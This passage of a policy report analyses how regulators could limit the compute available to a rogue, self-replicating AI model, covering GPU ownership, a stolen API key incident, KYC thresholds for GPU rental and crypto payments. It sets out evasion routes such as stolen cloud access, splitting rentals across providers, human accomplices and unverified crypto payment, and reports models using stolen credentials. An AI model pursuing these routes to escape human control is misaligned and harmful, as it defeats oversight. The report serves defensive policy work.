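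Limiting a rogue model's compute is useful because many kinds of harm take a lot of work. Five agents can't break into as many organizations, or run as many frauds, as 5,000 can. The limit also slows training, since a few dozen GPUs would need decades to train a successor with 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, the operation's 400 GPUs would need two years, and the large organization's 80,000 GPUs would need less than four days. A limit on growth could therefore keep a large successor out of reach even if nobody reports the training run.

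Scale matters less when one success is enough to cause serious harm. A few capable agents might disable an important computer system or help someone make a biological weapon, so limiting the model to five copies might not prevent such harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that copies that evade detection will replace those that don't. Slow, partial shutdowns could therefore leave the copies that are hardest to find. This is a good reason to shut down the machines already found at about the same time when possible, though waiting to find more gives the model time to spread.

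A limit set as a number of GPUs also weakens over time. vLLM's reported improvement from 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second came from better software on the same type of GPU, and it would let 400 GPUs do the work of almost 600. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also predicts that smaller models and more efficient ways of running them will lower the hardware requirement. To keep a rogue model below 5,000 agents, a regulator would have to recalculate the limit regularly, probably at least once a year.

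## Finding where the capacity is: large clouds, GPU rental markets and private machines

A rogue model the size of Mistral Large 4 needs 8 to 16 data-center GPUs to run at all, about 400 to run 5,000 agents and about 80,000 to run a million. To keep the model from getting these GPUs, a regulator has to know who owns the world's AI chips, who rents them, and who would notice if a customer were misrepresenting itself.

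### Who owns the chips

The best public figures on AI chip ownership come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts all chips to "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

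Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers at the largest scale, owned 71 percent of that capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else owned a little under a quarter, or almost 5 million H100-equivalents.

The world's total AI compute is uncertain and growing quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026, put it above 15 million H100 equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in global top 60*, gives 12 million for about 60 very large sites and calls this 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. That is probably too high, because some of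 those sites were still under construction. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, 20 million would become about 32 million by the middle of 2026. The 20 million figure is the better base for calculations because it matches the ownership shares, but any safety margin calculated from it is already out of date.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining quarter. Its most important owners are probably the "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-center capacity, enough to power roughly 600,000 H100s. Other large neoclouds include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are at least dozens more. The quarter also includes companies that buy chips for their own use and research organizations such as the US national laboratories.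 Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of that hardware, so it overlaps with the other groups. Epoch AI gives no shares for resellers, peer-to-peer markets, universities or individuals. Data on these groups is the worst, and a small rogue deployment would be hardest to find among them.

Large AI developers own little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its from Amazon and Google. xAI was the exception among independent developers, since it owned most of the chips it used before SpaceX acquired it. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, although their share may rise a lot within a few years. Rules that cover only those developers would therefore miss most of the hardware on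 which a copy of a rogue model could run.

### The owner may not know the user

Ownership figures show who could disconnect a chip but not who is using it. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. When capacity is rented out twice, the company in the middle may be the only one that knows who the customer is. If investigators trace a rogue model to a particular building, the owner of the machines may be able to tell them only that Microsoft is the tenant.

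The hyperscalers also don't rent out all of their capacity. Meta has no cloud business, and both Meta and Google use large numbers of chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. Outside customers can't rent those chips, but a model already working inside the company might gain access to them, so keeping a rogue model off them is a matter of internal security.

Counting H100-equivalents also understates how useful the newest chips are for running agents. Epoch AI measures this with a separate index of how many agents a chip can serve at once when each has a long text in memory. Li reports that the world's capacity by this measure grew 4.6-fold in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, says that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provide about 73 percent of agent capacity but only 50 percent of peak computing power.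 One GB300, a top Blackwell chip, counts for as much as eight H200s from the generation before. The index measures potential, and when Epoch AI checked it on the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed.

Regulators should have a better chance of finding a rogue model that tries to run a million agents, because it will look for Blackwell chips, which are recent enough that the sellers should still know who bought them. A model trying only to survive can use older hardware, which may be harder to trace because it has had more time to be resold.

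### Comparing the places a model could run

The first two columns of the table below use Epoch AI's figures where it has any. The other three are rough judgments.

| Where | Capacity | Whom a regulator must reach | Identity checks | View of abnormal use | Speed of cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 71% of AI compute, partly for internal use | 5 companies | Strictest, especially for long contracts | Good for spending and traffic, poor for what a customer's model is doing | Minutes, once someone decides |
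| AI developers' servers | Mostly rented, so counted under the clouds | A handful of companies | Staff and API accounts | Best, since the developer can inspect its own models | Minutes, once someone decides |
| Specialized GPU clouds | No total; the largest has 850 megawatts | Dozens of companies | Uneven | Similar to hyperscalers, with smaller security teams | Minutes to hours |
| Resellers and peer-to-peer markets | Unknown | Many small firms, plus the owners of the machines | Often light | Poor; a platform may see little beyond payments | Fast for one rental, slow across many platforms |
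| Companies, universities and laboratories | Unknown | Probably thousands of institutions | Employees and researchers only | Good on a well-run cluster, poor elsewhere | Hours if the owner cooperates |
| Individuals | Unknown, mostly consumer chips | Millions of people | None after the sale | None from outside | Days to months, by search or seizure |

From top to bottom, the number of people to contact rises from five to millions, each of them holds less capacity, and identity checks get weaker.

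The private gaming machines in the last row are less worrying than they look, because they are poorly suited to running a large model. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory holds a fiftieth of what Mistral Large 4 needs at 8 bits. Someone could put 50 such cards in one room, but a model spread over 50 hacked home computers would have to send data over slow, unreliable connections for every token. Still, private gaming machines are well suited to running a small model.

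### What concentration gives a regulator

Five companies, all based in one country, own most of the world's AI compute, so a government can bring that compute under a rule by negotiating with those five. They also have the staff to carry out complicated instructions. Control of computing sites, like ownership of chips, is concentrated. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report in which nine companies control about 70 percent of the market for AI computing hubs. American companies run 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

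Even if controls at the five hyperscalers worked perfectly, about 6 million H100-equivalents would remain outside them. Five thousand rogue agents would need less than 0.01 percent of that remaining capacity. A million would need 1.3 percent, which would be hard to hide. That many GPUs is more than a tenth of what CoreWeave could power, so the model would have to become one of the largest customers of a large neocloud or split its rentals among many smaller ones.

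Suppose the controls also covered the neoclouds, China and most private clusters, so that only 1 percent of the world's AI compute remained outside them. That 1 percent is 200,000 H100-equivalents, and lawful customers would be using nearly all of it. If a rogue model obtained one in a hundred of those chips, it would have 2,000 GPUs, enough for 25,000 agents. To leave fewer than 400 GPUs uncovered worldwide, the controls would need to reach more than 99.998 percent of capacity, and no rule on any product comes close to that. But a million agents would need 40 percent of the uncovered chips, and the other customers would very likely notice a shortage that large.

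The concentration of computing capacity helps a lot against a very large rogue organization but hardly at all against a small one. To limit medium-sized ones, a regulator also has to reach the neoclouds and larger resellers, which means dozens or perhaps hundreds of firms. Banking supervisors deal with far more, so the number is manageable, but many of the firms are young and some are abroad.

Chinese companies' 5 percent is about 1 million H100-equivalents, most of it probably located in China, where an American order has no force. Smuggled chips add to that total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. That is too few to change the balance between the two countries but enough for 250 rogue operations of 400 GPUs each. The smuggling also shows that buyers can get data-center chips in bulk even when the country that controls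 their sale prohibits it.

Growth in computing capacity also makes the regulator's job harder. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The share of total capacity outside the five hyperscalers has been falling by four or five percentage points a year. If that continues while total capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, the capacity outside the five will still more than double.

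### Renting, stealing or building

A rogue model can get computing capacity by renting it, using someone else's without permission, or having people buy and install chips for it. Renting by the hour and using stolen accounts look easiest, because both give access within minutes to machines that someone else has installed and maintains.

Renting from a large cloud means getting past its identity checks, spending limits and fraud controls. Smaller markets have fewer checks but less capacity. Some have only hundreds of suitable GPUs, though that is still enough to run a few copies of the model. Long-term contracts offer far more capacity, but providers normally want the customer to be a vetted company with a credit history.

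Building a cluster gives a model the most control but is probably the hardest route. It requires a large sum up front, a building, and workers, any of whom might become suspicious, talk to the police or steal the chips. Splitting the cluster across many small sites makes it harder to find but requires more helpers. For now, the first two routes are a greater concern than rogue models buying their own data centers.

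Stolen access suits a model that is good at breaking into computer systems. The model needs no money or company to get it, and the stolen account has already passed the provider's checks. Criminals have used stolen cloud accounts for years to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense, and more recently to run AI models. Universities and public laboratories are attractive targets because they often have many GPUs and weaker security than commercial providers. AI models have also used stolen credentials themselves. OpenAI's models used them to break into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*.

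Stolen access is vulnerable because the owner can revoke it as soon as they notice the theft, and providers look for sudden jumps in spending. The time to detection therefore matters most, and in one well-documented case it was discouragingly long.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do and would seem better placed than most to spot misuse of an AI account. An API key is a code that lets software use a model and charges the use to an account. The attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, as METR (2026) disclosed at the end of August. The key had been on a researcher's personal cloud machine, in an application whose login check had silently failed.

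METR gives several reasons why it didn't notice. Its normal work involves enormous numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to odd error messages about usage limits. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

At $3 per GPU-hour, $600,000 would rent about 400 GPUs for three weeks, enough to run 5,000 agents. The provider probably used fewer GPUs to serve the thieves, because API prices include a margin. Even so, they stole far more compute than a few agents need to keep running.

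But the attackers did not gain control of any GPUs. They could send requests to publicly available models on the developer's hardware but could not have loaded a model of their own. A theft like this would help an agent that does its reasoning through an API, but it would not provide a place to run a copy of stolen weights, which needs a cloud account with GPUs. The developer could also have ended the attackers' access by canceling one key.

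METR has since added spending alerts where it can and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys. Most companies with an API account could adopt these ordinary measures right away. The case also suggests that unauthorized use may be easiest to hide in the accounts with the heaviest legitimate use, because a large testing organization's normal spending will look unusual to a provider every week.

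Two months later, attackers ran a long campaign against METR's public systems, relying heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR found no evidence that they got any non-public data, but it learned of the campaign from a tip-off and of a flaw in one of its services from an independent researcher. A rogue model looking for stolen access would thus be competing with human thieves, and defenses against them would work against it too.

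### Could a rogue model pay its own way?

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated whether a model could replicate autonomously, meaning support itself outside human control by earning money, renting GPUs and installing more copies of itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* draws on METR's work from that year and adds the requirement that the model adapt when people try to stop it. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, called the threat under-discussed, thought the world was approaching a point of no return and proposed a nonproliferation treaty.

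The economic argument is that if a copy reliably earns more than its hardware costs, it can use the surplus to rent more hardware, and the number of copies grows exponentially. An eight-GPU machine rents for $24 an hour, which a lone agent would have to earn by itself, but if 100 agents share the machine, each has to earn only 24 cents an hour.

| Scale | Income needed per year | Income needed per agent per hour |
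|---|---|---|
| 5 agents on 5 machines | $1 million | $24 |
| 5,000 agents | $11 million | $0.24 |
| 1 million agents | $2.1 billion | $0.24 |

The first step is therefore the most expensive one per agent, and a model that gets past it has a much easier time.

Honest work may not pay even 24 cents for long. Lawful companies can rent the same GPUs to run agents, and competition should push the price of that work down toward the cost of the compute. A rogue model also has costs they don't, such as false identities, spare machines and closed accounts. Crime is therefore the more likely source of income, since fraud doesn't have to compete on price.

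Skeptics answered in 2024 that the crime might be hard to stop, but paying for compute would be relatively easy to block. A fraudster can pick victims anywhere in the world but has to rent from a company that owns GPUs and keeps records of its customers. This argument is good wherever providers know who their customers are, but weaker for a purchase as small as a single server, because some sellers barely check who is renting.

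Those who took the threat seriously pictured dozens or hundreds of separate groups of agents, some of which could run in rented offices. Each group would have its own accounts, hardware and security, so that finding one would not expose the others. People who held this view pointed out that police forces have rarely managed to eliminate a hacker network or an insurgency. The comparison is fair, but such networks also rarely grow to the size of a large company. The same people conceded that rogue models would probably not get even 5 percent of the world's GPUs, and they thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply.

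The skeptics also argued that a rogue model would fall behind unless it improved as fast as the leading developers' models, because it would be hiding from the authorities while millions of lawful agents worked in the open with far more hardware. The ownership figures support this. An operation with 400 GPUs has about one in 50,000 of the world's H100-equivalents, and even an operation with a million agents would have only about one in 250. A rogue model could try to steal newer weights instead of training its own, which would help it keep up in ability but not in the number of agents.

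Whether lawful agents outnumber a rogue model matters most if the danger is that the model outgrows human institutions. It matters less for theft, blackmail or an attack on a hospital, because criminals do damage despite being outnumbered. The lawful agents also help only if someone assigns them to defense.

### What has changed since 2024

Models' limited capability was the main reason to doubt that any of this was close. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5 completed software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half of the time, well below the weeks-long tasks that it suggested replication would require. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, cites a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of tasks agents can complete. At that rate, the figure would reach about 30 hours by November 2026, nearly a working week. Although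 this is an extrapolation, and succeeding half of the time is not good enough for a model that has to keep its accounts open every day, the gap is much smaller than it was in 2025.

The same paper says that once an agent leaves its original infrastructure and starts replicating, "there is no single off switch." It also finds that an agent acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than one a person deliberately releases. A human accomplice can open accounts, pass identity checks and receive deliveries, so early cases are likely to involve one.

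Experts still disagreed in September 2026 about whether anyone would turn off a rogue model running on outside GPUs. The owners of the GPUs can still turn them off once they have a reason to, so Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, overstated the problem when he told Gulf News that such a model would have no one to turn it off. His reason was that the model would either pay for the service itself or run at the expense of people who didn't know it was there.

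Running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than serving millions of users. Even a model ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 would fit on 80 to 160 GPUs, and every neocloud that Epoch AI lists by name has far more than that. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called an AI takeover of the internet unrealistic for now because today's most capable models need "massive data centers just to run them" and very little infrastructure could host them. He is right about serving millions of users, but not about running a single copy.

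## Verifying who rents GPUs

A rogue model that needs only one server can rent it from the seller with the weakest customer checks. A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would require every seller to make the same checks. Banks have long had to verify their customers to stop money laundering and terrorist financing, and compute providers could copy much of the procedure. However, the best-developed KYC proposals for compute are aimed at companies that train very large models.

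### The scheme proposed for training

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government require such checks. Under their scheme, a provider would do the following:

1. Identify the customer. A company gives its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and senior managers, and the provider checks them against government registries.
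2. Identify who stands behind it. The provider records each beneficial owner, meaning any individual who owns at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it.
3. Ask what the compute is for and whether the customer will rent it on to anyone else.
4. Score the risk. Warning signs include a name on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than today's best models need.
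5. Keep records of what it supplied and what it refused.
6. Watch for change, such as a customer who said it would run models but seems to be training one.
7. Report high-risk customers to the government, and share information with other providers to catch evasion.
8. Refuse the customer or cut it off if it fails the checks or breaks the rules.

The checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at the total FLOP used to train models like GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total without looking at the customer's code or data. Providers would get warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would end access at 100 percent if the customer hadn't completed the checks. Developers of frontier models use vastly more compute than everyone else, so Egan and Heim expected few customers to come near the threshold,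 which would keep the scheme's costs low.

Inference has no such gap, because customers who run models rent every quantity from one GPU to many thousands. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an operation with 5,000 agents would take about two years to set off even the 50 percent warning. Egan and Heim expressly left inference out, but in a footnote they imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute, and they recommend verifying that customers are legitimate legal entities.

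*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they protect the models and data on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they log who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some properties of the work, such as whether it is training or inference. As enforcers, they refuse or disconnect customers who break the rules. The paper's examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that acts like a worm. Airlines similarly keep passenger records, check passports and deny boarding.

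Good records may be more useful against a rogue model than identity checks at sign-up. A model with a convincing false identity will pass the check, but once investigators have found one of its accounts, they can use records of payments, contacts and machines to find the others.

### American rules ask whether the customer is foreign

In 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify and record who opens accounts with them, to defend against malicious hacking. Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train highly capable models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but a proposed rule is not binding until the department issues a final version. Because the rule would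 have covered small accounts, it would have been useful against a model running on a single server, though the model could have avoided it by renting through an American.

The newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they may not buy. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

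The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s. That many H100s could run more than 9,000 agents.

Several features of this rule would suit a scheme for inference. It counts capacity instead of accumulated FLOP, covers running models as well as training them, and continues to apply after the sale. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center that later starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold needs a license to do so. Suppliers have to review the data center's own checks on its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that they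 must keep records of those checks, and that a data center's failure to provide enough information is a red flag the supplier has to resolve before shipping. This gives a small GPU cloud abroad a reason to comply even though it may care little about an American regulator, because it wants its next shipment of chips.

Still, the rule would rarely catch a rogue model. It covers data centers outside the United States and customers tied to the listed countries, so it misses a front company registered in Ohio or Ireland. The bureau adds up capacity only across "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and workloads as a single unit. Two unrelated providers could therefore each rent 700 GPUs to the same restricted customer.

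Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. The bureau had also asked Congress for a new law, apparently believing it needed one.

That law is the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls exports. The U.S. House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November (Mint, *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*), and it lapses if the Senate doesn't do so before this Congress ends in January 2027. Some members of Congress also want stricter chip controls in the year-end defense bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech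 Policy Roundup*). The act would only partly help against a rogue model, because it defines remote access as access by a "foreign person".

Other governments have done less about GPU rental. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Those disclosures would show where chips are but not who rents them. The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on developers, not on companies that rent out GPUs.

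### Choosing what to count

A verification scheme for inference should apply to both domestic and foreign customers, and it needs a threshold that a running model would cross. A provider could count the GPUs a customer rents at one time, the GPU-hours it uses in a month, or the money it spends.

The number of GPUs rented is the best starting point for deciding whom to verify, because the provider can run the checks before any model loads. However, eight B200s have more than twice the memory of eight H100s. Total processing performance adjusts for speed but not for memory, so the lowest tier of a scheme should also count memory.

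A limit on GPU-hours can distinguish a short experiment from a job that never stops. One eight-GPU machine running continuously uses 5,760 GPU-hours in 30 days. It would exceed a limit of 5,000, while a laboratory that rents 64 GPUs for three days would use only 4,608. However, the machine takes 26 days to reach the limit, so a model could move to a new account in the third week and restart the count from zero.

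Spending is easier to measure than GPU count or GPU-hours, but less reliable. $15,000 buys 5,000 GPU-hours at $3 each but 7,500 at $2, and a customer with free credits may spend nothing. It makes sense to count GPUs first, use GPU-hours to find small rentals that run for a long time, and use spending limits only for prepaid accounts.

### Thresholds of 8, 64 and 1,000 GPUs

The table covers rules that make providers check anyone who rents at least 8, 64 or 1,000 GPUs. It assumes that each eight-GPU machine holds one copy of a model like Mistral Large 4 at 8-bit precision and serves 100 agents.

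| Checks start at | Rent per year at that size | Most agents on one unchecked account | Unchecked accounts needed for 5,000 agents | Unchecked accounts needed for 1 million agents | Lawful customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | $210,000 | None, unless the model is compressed | Not possible without compression | Not possible without compression | Start-ups, university groups, firms that run their own chatbot, individuals renting a server for a day |
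| 64 GPUs | $1.7 million | 700 | 8 | 1,429 | Funded start-ups, larger laboratories, companies serving a product |
| 1,000 GPUs | $26 million | 12,400 | 1 | 81 | AI developers and very large companies |

The five agents that only want to survive, with 40 GPUs between them, would have to pass a check only at the lowest threshold.

A check at 1,000 GPUs would add little to what providers already do. Egan and Heim note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that providers may already vet these customers to make sure they will pay. The middle threshold is the most useful for limiting growth, because the customers it affects can handle the paperwork and a rogue operation would have to evade the check several times.

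Nobody publishes how many customers rent GPUs at each scale, but total capacity gives an upper limit. If customers rented all of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in blocks of eight, there could be at most 2.5 million customers at any one time. The limit falls to about 310,000 with blocks of 64 and to 20,000 with blocks of 1,000. The real numbers must be far lower, because a few companies use most of the chips. If customers rented a tenth of the world's capacity in blocks of eight, providers would have to check 250,000 of them. At an assumed $1,000 per customer per year, the checks would cost $250 million a year, or about 0.5 percent of the rent on those GPUs.

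For a customer who stays all year, that is a small surcharge. Someone who rents eight GPUs for one day pays $576, so the check would cost more than the computing. A full company investigation therefore makes no sense at the lowest threshold, and Egan and Heim suggest a way around this. They would combine light checks for all cloud customers, under the 2021 order, with thorough ones above the frontier threshold. For inference, the tiers could look like this:

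- Up to 400 gigabytes of GPU memory: a working payment method and contact details. A model with a trillion parameters wouldn't fit, because its weights take up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits.
- Above 400 gigabytes, which takes at least six H100s or three B200s: one verified person or company, with no questions about purpose. The customer could do this once and reuse the result with other providers.
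- From 64 GPUs, or after a month of continuous use at a smaller size: beneficial owners, a stated purpose, a person whom the provider can reach, and monitoring for change.
- From 1,000 GPUs: the full procedure, with visits to the customer and regular reports.

Smaller models would still fit in the lowest tier, and a model could try to connect several small rentals over an ordinary network, though it would run more slowly.

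### Following customers across providers and resellers

A customer could evade a 64-GPU threshold by renting 56 GPUs from each of eight companies. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers evaded this rule by splitting payments across days and accounts, a practice called structuring. Congress then made structuring a crime. A compute law could similarly criminalize splitting GPU rentals to stay under the threshold, though the penalty would deter only the humans involved.

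To detect a customer who splits rentals among several providers, the providers have to compare their customers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Competitors who share customer data may break American antitrust law, but the authorities have said that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats is unlikely to raise concerns. Congress could also write an explicit exemption.

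Providers should match beneficial owners as well as account names, because otherwise one person could rent through eight companies. Matching would still fail if each company had a different owner. Providers would then need to find other links between the accounts, such as a common source of money or the same contact details. This is slower and produces more mistakes, so it is better suited to an investigation after one account has been found than to screening every new customer.

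Resellers create a different gap, because the owner of the GPUs may know only the reseller and not its customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask about anyone who rents the compute onward, and the November 2026 rule covers access through intermediaries. An inference scheme could let a reseller either check its own customers to the same standard and keep the records ready for inspection, or accept the limits on a single unidentified customer for everything it rents. Chip sellers can also apply pressure. According to Mint, Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, and it could also refuse to supply clouds that don't know who their customers are.

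### Prepaid credit, cryptocurrency and agents that pay

When a customer pays by card or bank transfer, the provider benefits from the bank having verified the account holder, and the bank may also notice fraud and reverse the payment. Prepaid credit and cryptocurrency can remove these safeguards.

Providers can easily limit prepaid credit. An account with $500 of credit could run an eight-GPU machine for about 21 hours. If a provider also limits unidentified accounts to 400 gigabytes of memory and doesn't let them pool their credit, those accounts are of little use for running a large model.

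Cryptocurrency allows much larger sums. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that its payments are irreversible and that users can open accounts and move funds without registering or identifying themselves. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, explains that in traditional finance an agent must open an account and pass identity checks and money-laundering screening before it can deal with anyone, while on public blockchains programs can already control an address and send payments from it. Coinbase offers a protocol called x402 that lets agents pay for online services in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value.

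It is unclear how much agents will use these payments. Allen and colleagues find them promising because of their low fees, but think supporters have mostly shown that they are possible, not that they work better than ordinary payments. Providers could still accept cryptocurrency if they verified customers' identities themselves, at a lower threshold than for customers who pay through a bank. But a rogue model could start with a single provider that accepts cryptocurrency without verifying anyone.

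Companies will want lawful agents that buy computing capacity when a job requires it, so a provider can't treat every order placed by software as suspicious. Gong describes agents as acting under a mandate from a person or institution that remains legally responsible, and calls part of the checks this would require "Know Your Agent." For GPU rental, the provider would verify that person or institution, record the agent's spending limit, and stop the rental when the agent exceeds it. The responsible person would also have to confirm any move into a higher tier through a channel that the agent doesn't control.

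This protects a company whose agent has started renting machines without permission, but it doesn't help if the responsible person is working for the model.

### Whether a model could pass the checks

In RepliBench, published in April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on some of the skills needed for autonomous replication. The models could rent and start machines from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks. The institute divided replication into obtaining resources, copying out the weights, installing them on new hardware and continuing to run there, and it wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and on nine counting only the hardest versions.

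Those results were a good sign for KYC in early 2025. But the tests are now more than a year and a half old, and AI agents have since become able to complete much longer tasks, so KYC schemes should not assume that models will keep failing. Whether a model passes also depends on which kind of check providers use, since a live call with a careful employee is a very different obstacle from an online form.

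Even a perfect identity check could miss a rogue AI that rents GPUs through a human accomplice. The accomplice might work for pay, out of conviction, or in the belief that the client is an ordinary company. He could register a business in his own name, show a real passport and answer the phone. The usual definition of a beneficial owner covers only individuals, so he could truthfully state that he owns the whole company. The check would establish that a real person is answerable for the account, but not who decides how it is used.

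Forcing a model to recruit people is still useful, because any of them could become frightened, talk to a friend or demand more money. Suppose that thorough checks start at 64 GPUs and providers reliably add up each owner's rentals. Each helper can then supply at most seven machines without facing those checks, so 5,000 agents require eight helpers and a million require more than 1,400. If each helper has an independent one in ten chance of exposing the model, there is a 43 percent chance that all eight stay quiet. With 1,400 helpers, the chance is practically zero. The model could instead have one helper go through the thorough checks, but that person would have to explain what the company does and keep the story consistent for as long as the provider watches.

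Risk scores could make that harder, although many of the warning signs that Egan and Heim list concern ties to countries such as China. To catch a rogue model, a provider would instead watch for a new company with no visible customers, an owner who can't explain the product, or growth in spending with no apparent source of income. Many honest start-ups also match that description. Suppose 250,000 customers include ten rogue accounts, and the score flags 90 percent of rogue accounts and 1 percent of lawful ones. It would flag nine rogue accounts and about 2,500 lawful customers. Dozens of companies sharing the work could afford to call each of them, but cutting them all off automatically would harm nearly 280 lawful customers for each rogue account stopped.

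### What banks' experience suggests

Identity rules cost banks a lot. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022 to comply with rules against financial crime. Those figures cover much more than identity checks, and banks have far more customers than GPU clouds. The $250 million in the example above would be 0.6 percent of the U.S. figure. The government also has to pay for enforcement. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, including money for 350 staff.

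For more than a decade after 1972, American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks followed them. In 1985, the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reporting then rose sharply across the industry. Customers also became more inventive about avoiding reports. A new agency for compute would probably need to fine a well-known provider early, and it should expect customers to look for ways to avoid being reported.

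Shell companies have been a problem for decades. Egan and Heim hoped that a new rule requiring American companies to tell FinCEN who owns them, due to start in January 2024, would also help compute providers. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers can't rely on a federal list of those companies' owners.

Banks also have the support of international institutions. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards and names countries that don't apply them, and the Egmont Group connects 166 national units that exchange financial intelligence. Compute has no similar institutions. Heim and colleagues warn that customers may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments take part. A rogue model could move abroad just by opening an account there. Limiting how many chips clouds can buy if they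 don't check their customers would probably work faster than waiting for a treaty, but it wouldn't affect the chips they already have.

Privacy is a stronger objection at the lower thresholds than at the higher ones. A company that rents 1,000 GPUs has lawyers and a public address, but a person who rents one server may be a journalist or a dissident with good reason to stay anonymous. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale compute unregulated partly to protect such people, and a check at eight GPUs would go against that advice. Egan and Heim's scheme avoids reading customers' data, but it would have providers store home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers. If dozens of small GPU clouds kept those files, thieves could steal identities from many new places, and a rogue model could use the stolen identities to open accounts. It would be safer for a few specialized firms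 to verify customers, give the GPU clouds only a confirmation, and release the name when a court or an emergency order requires it.

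## Limiting use of model APIs and of developers' own servers

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own hardware can count, slow down or refuse requests. These controls work very differently depending on whether the problem is the customer or the model. The customer is the problem when, for example, an agent working for a rogue model buys access to a well-behaved one because it has no GPUs of its own. In the other case, honest customers are using a misaligned model.

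### Controls on an API

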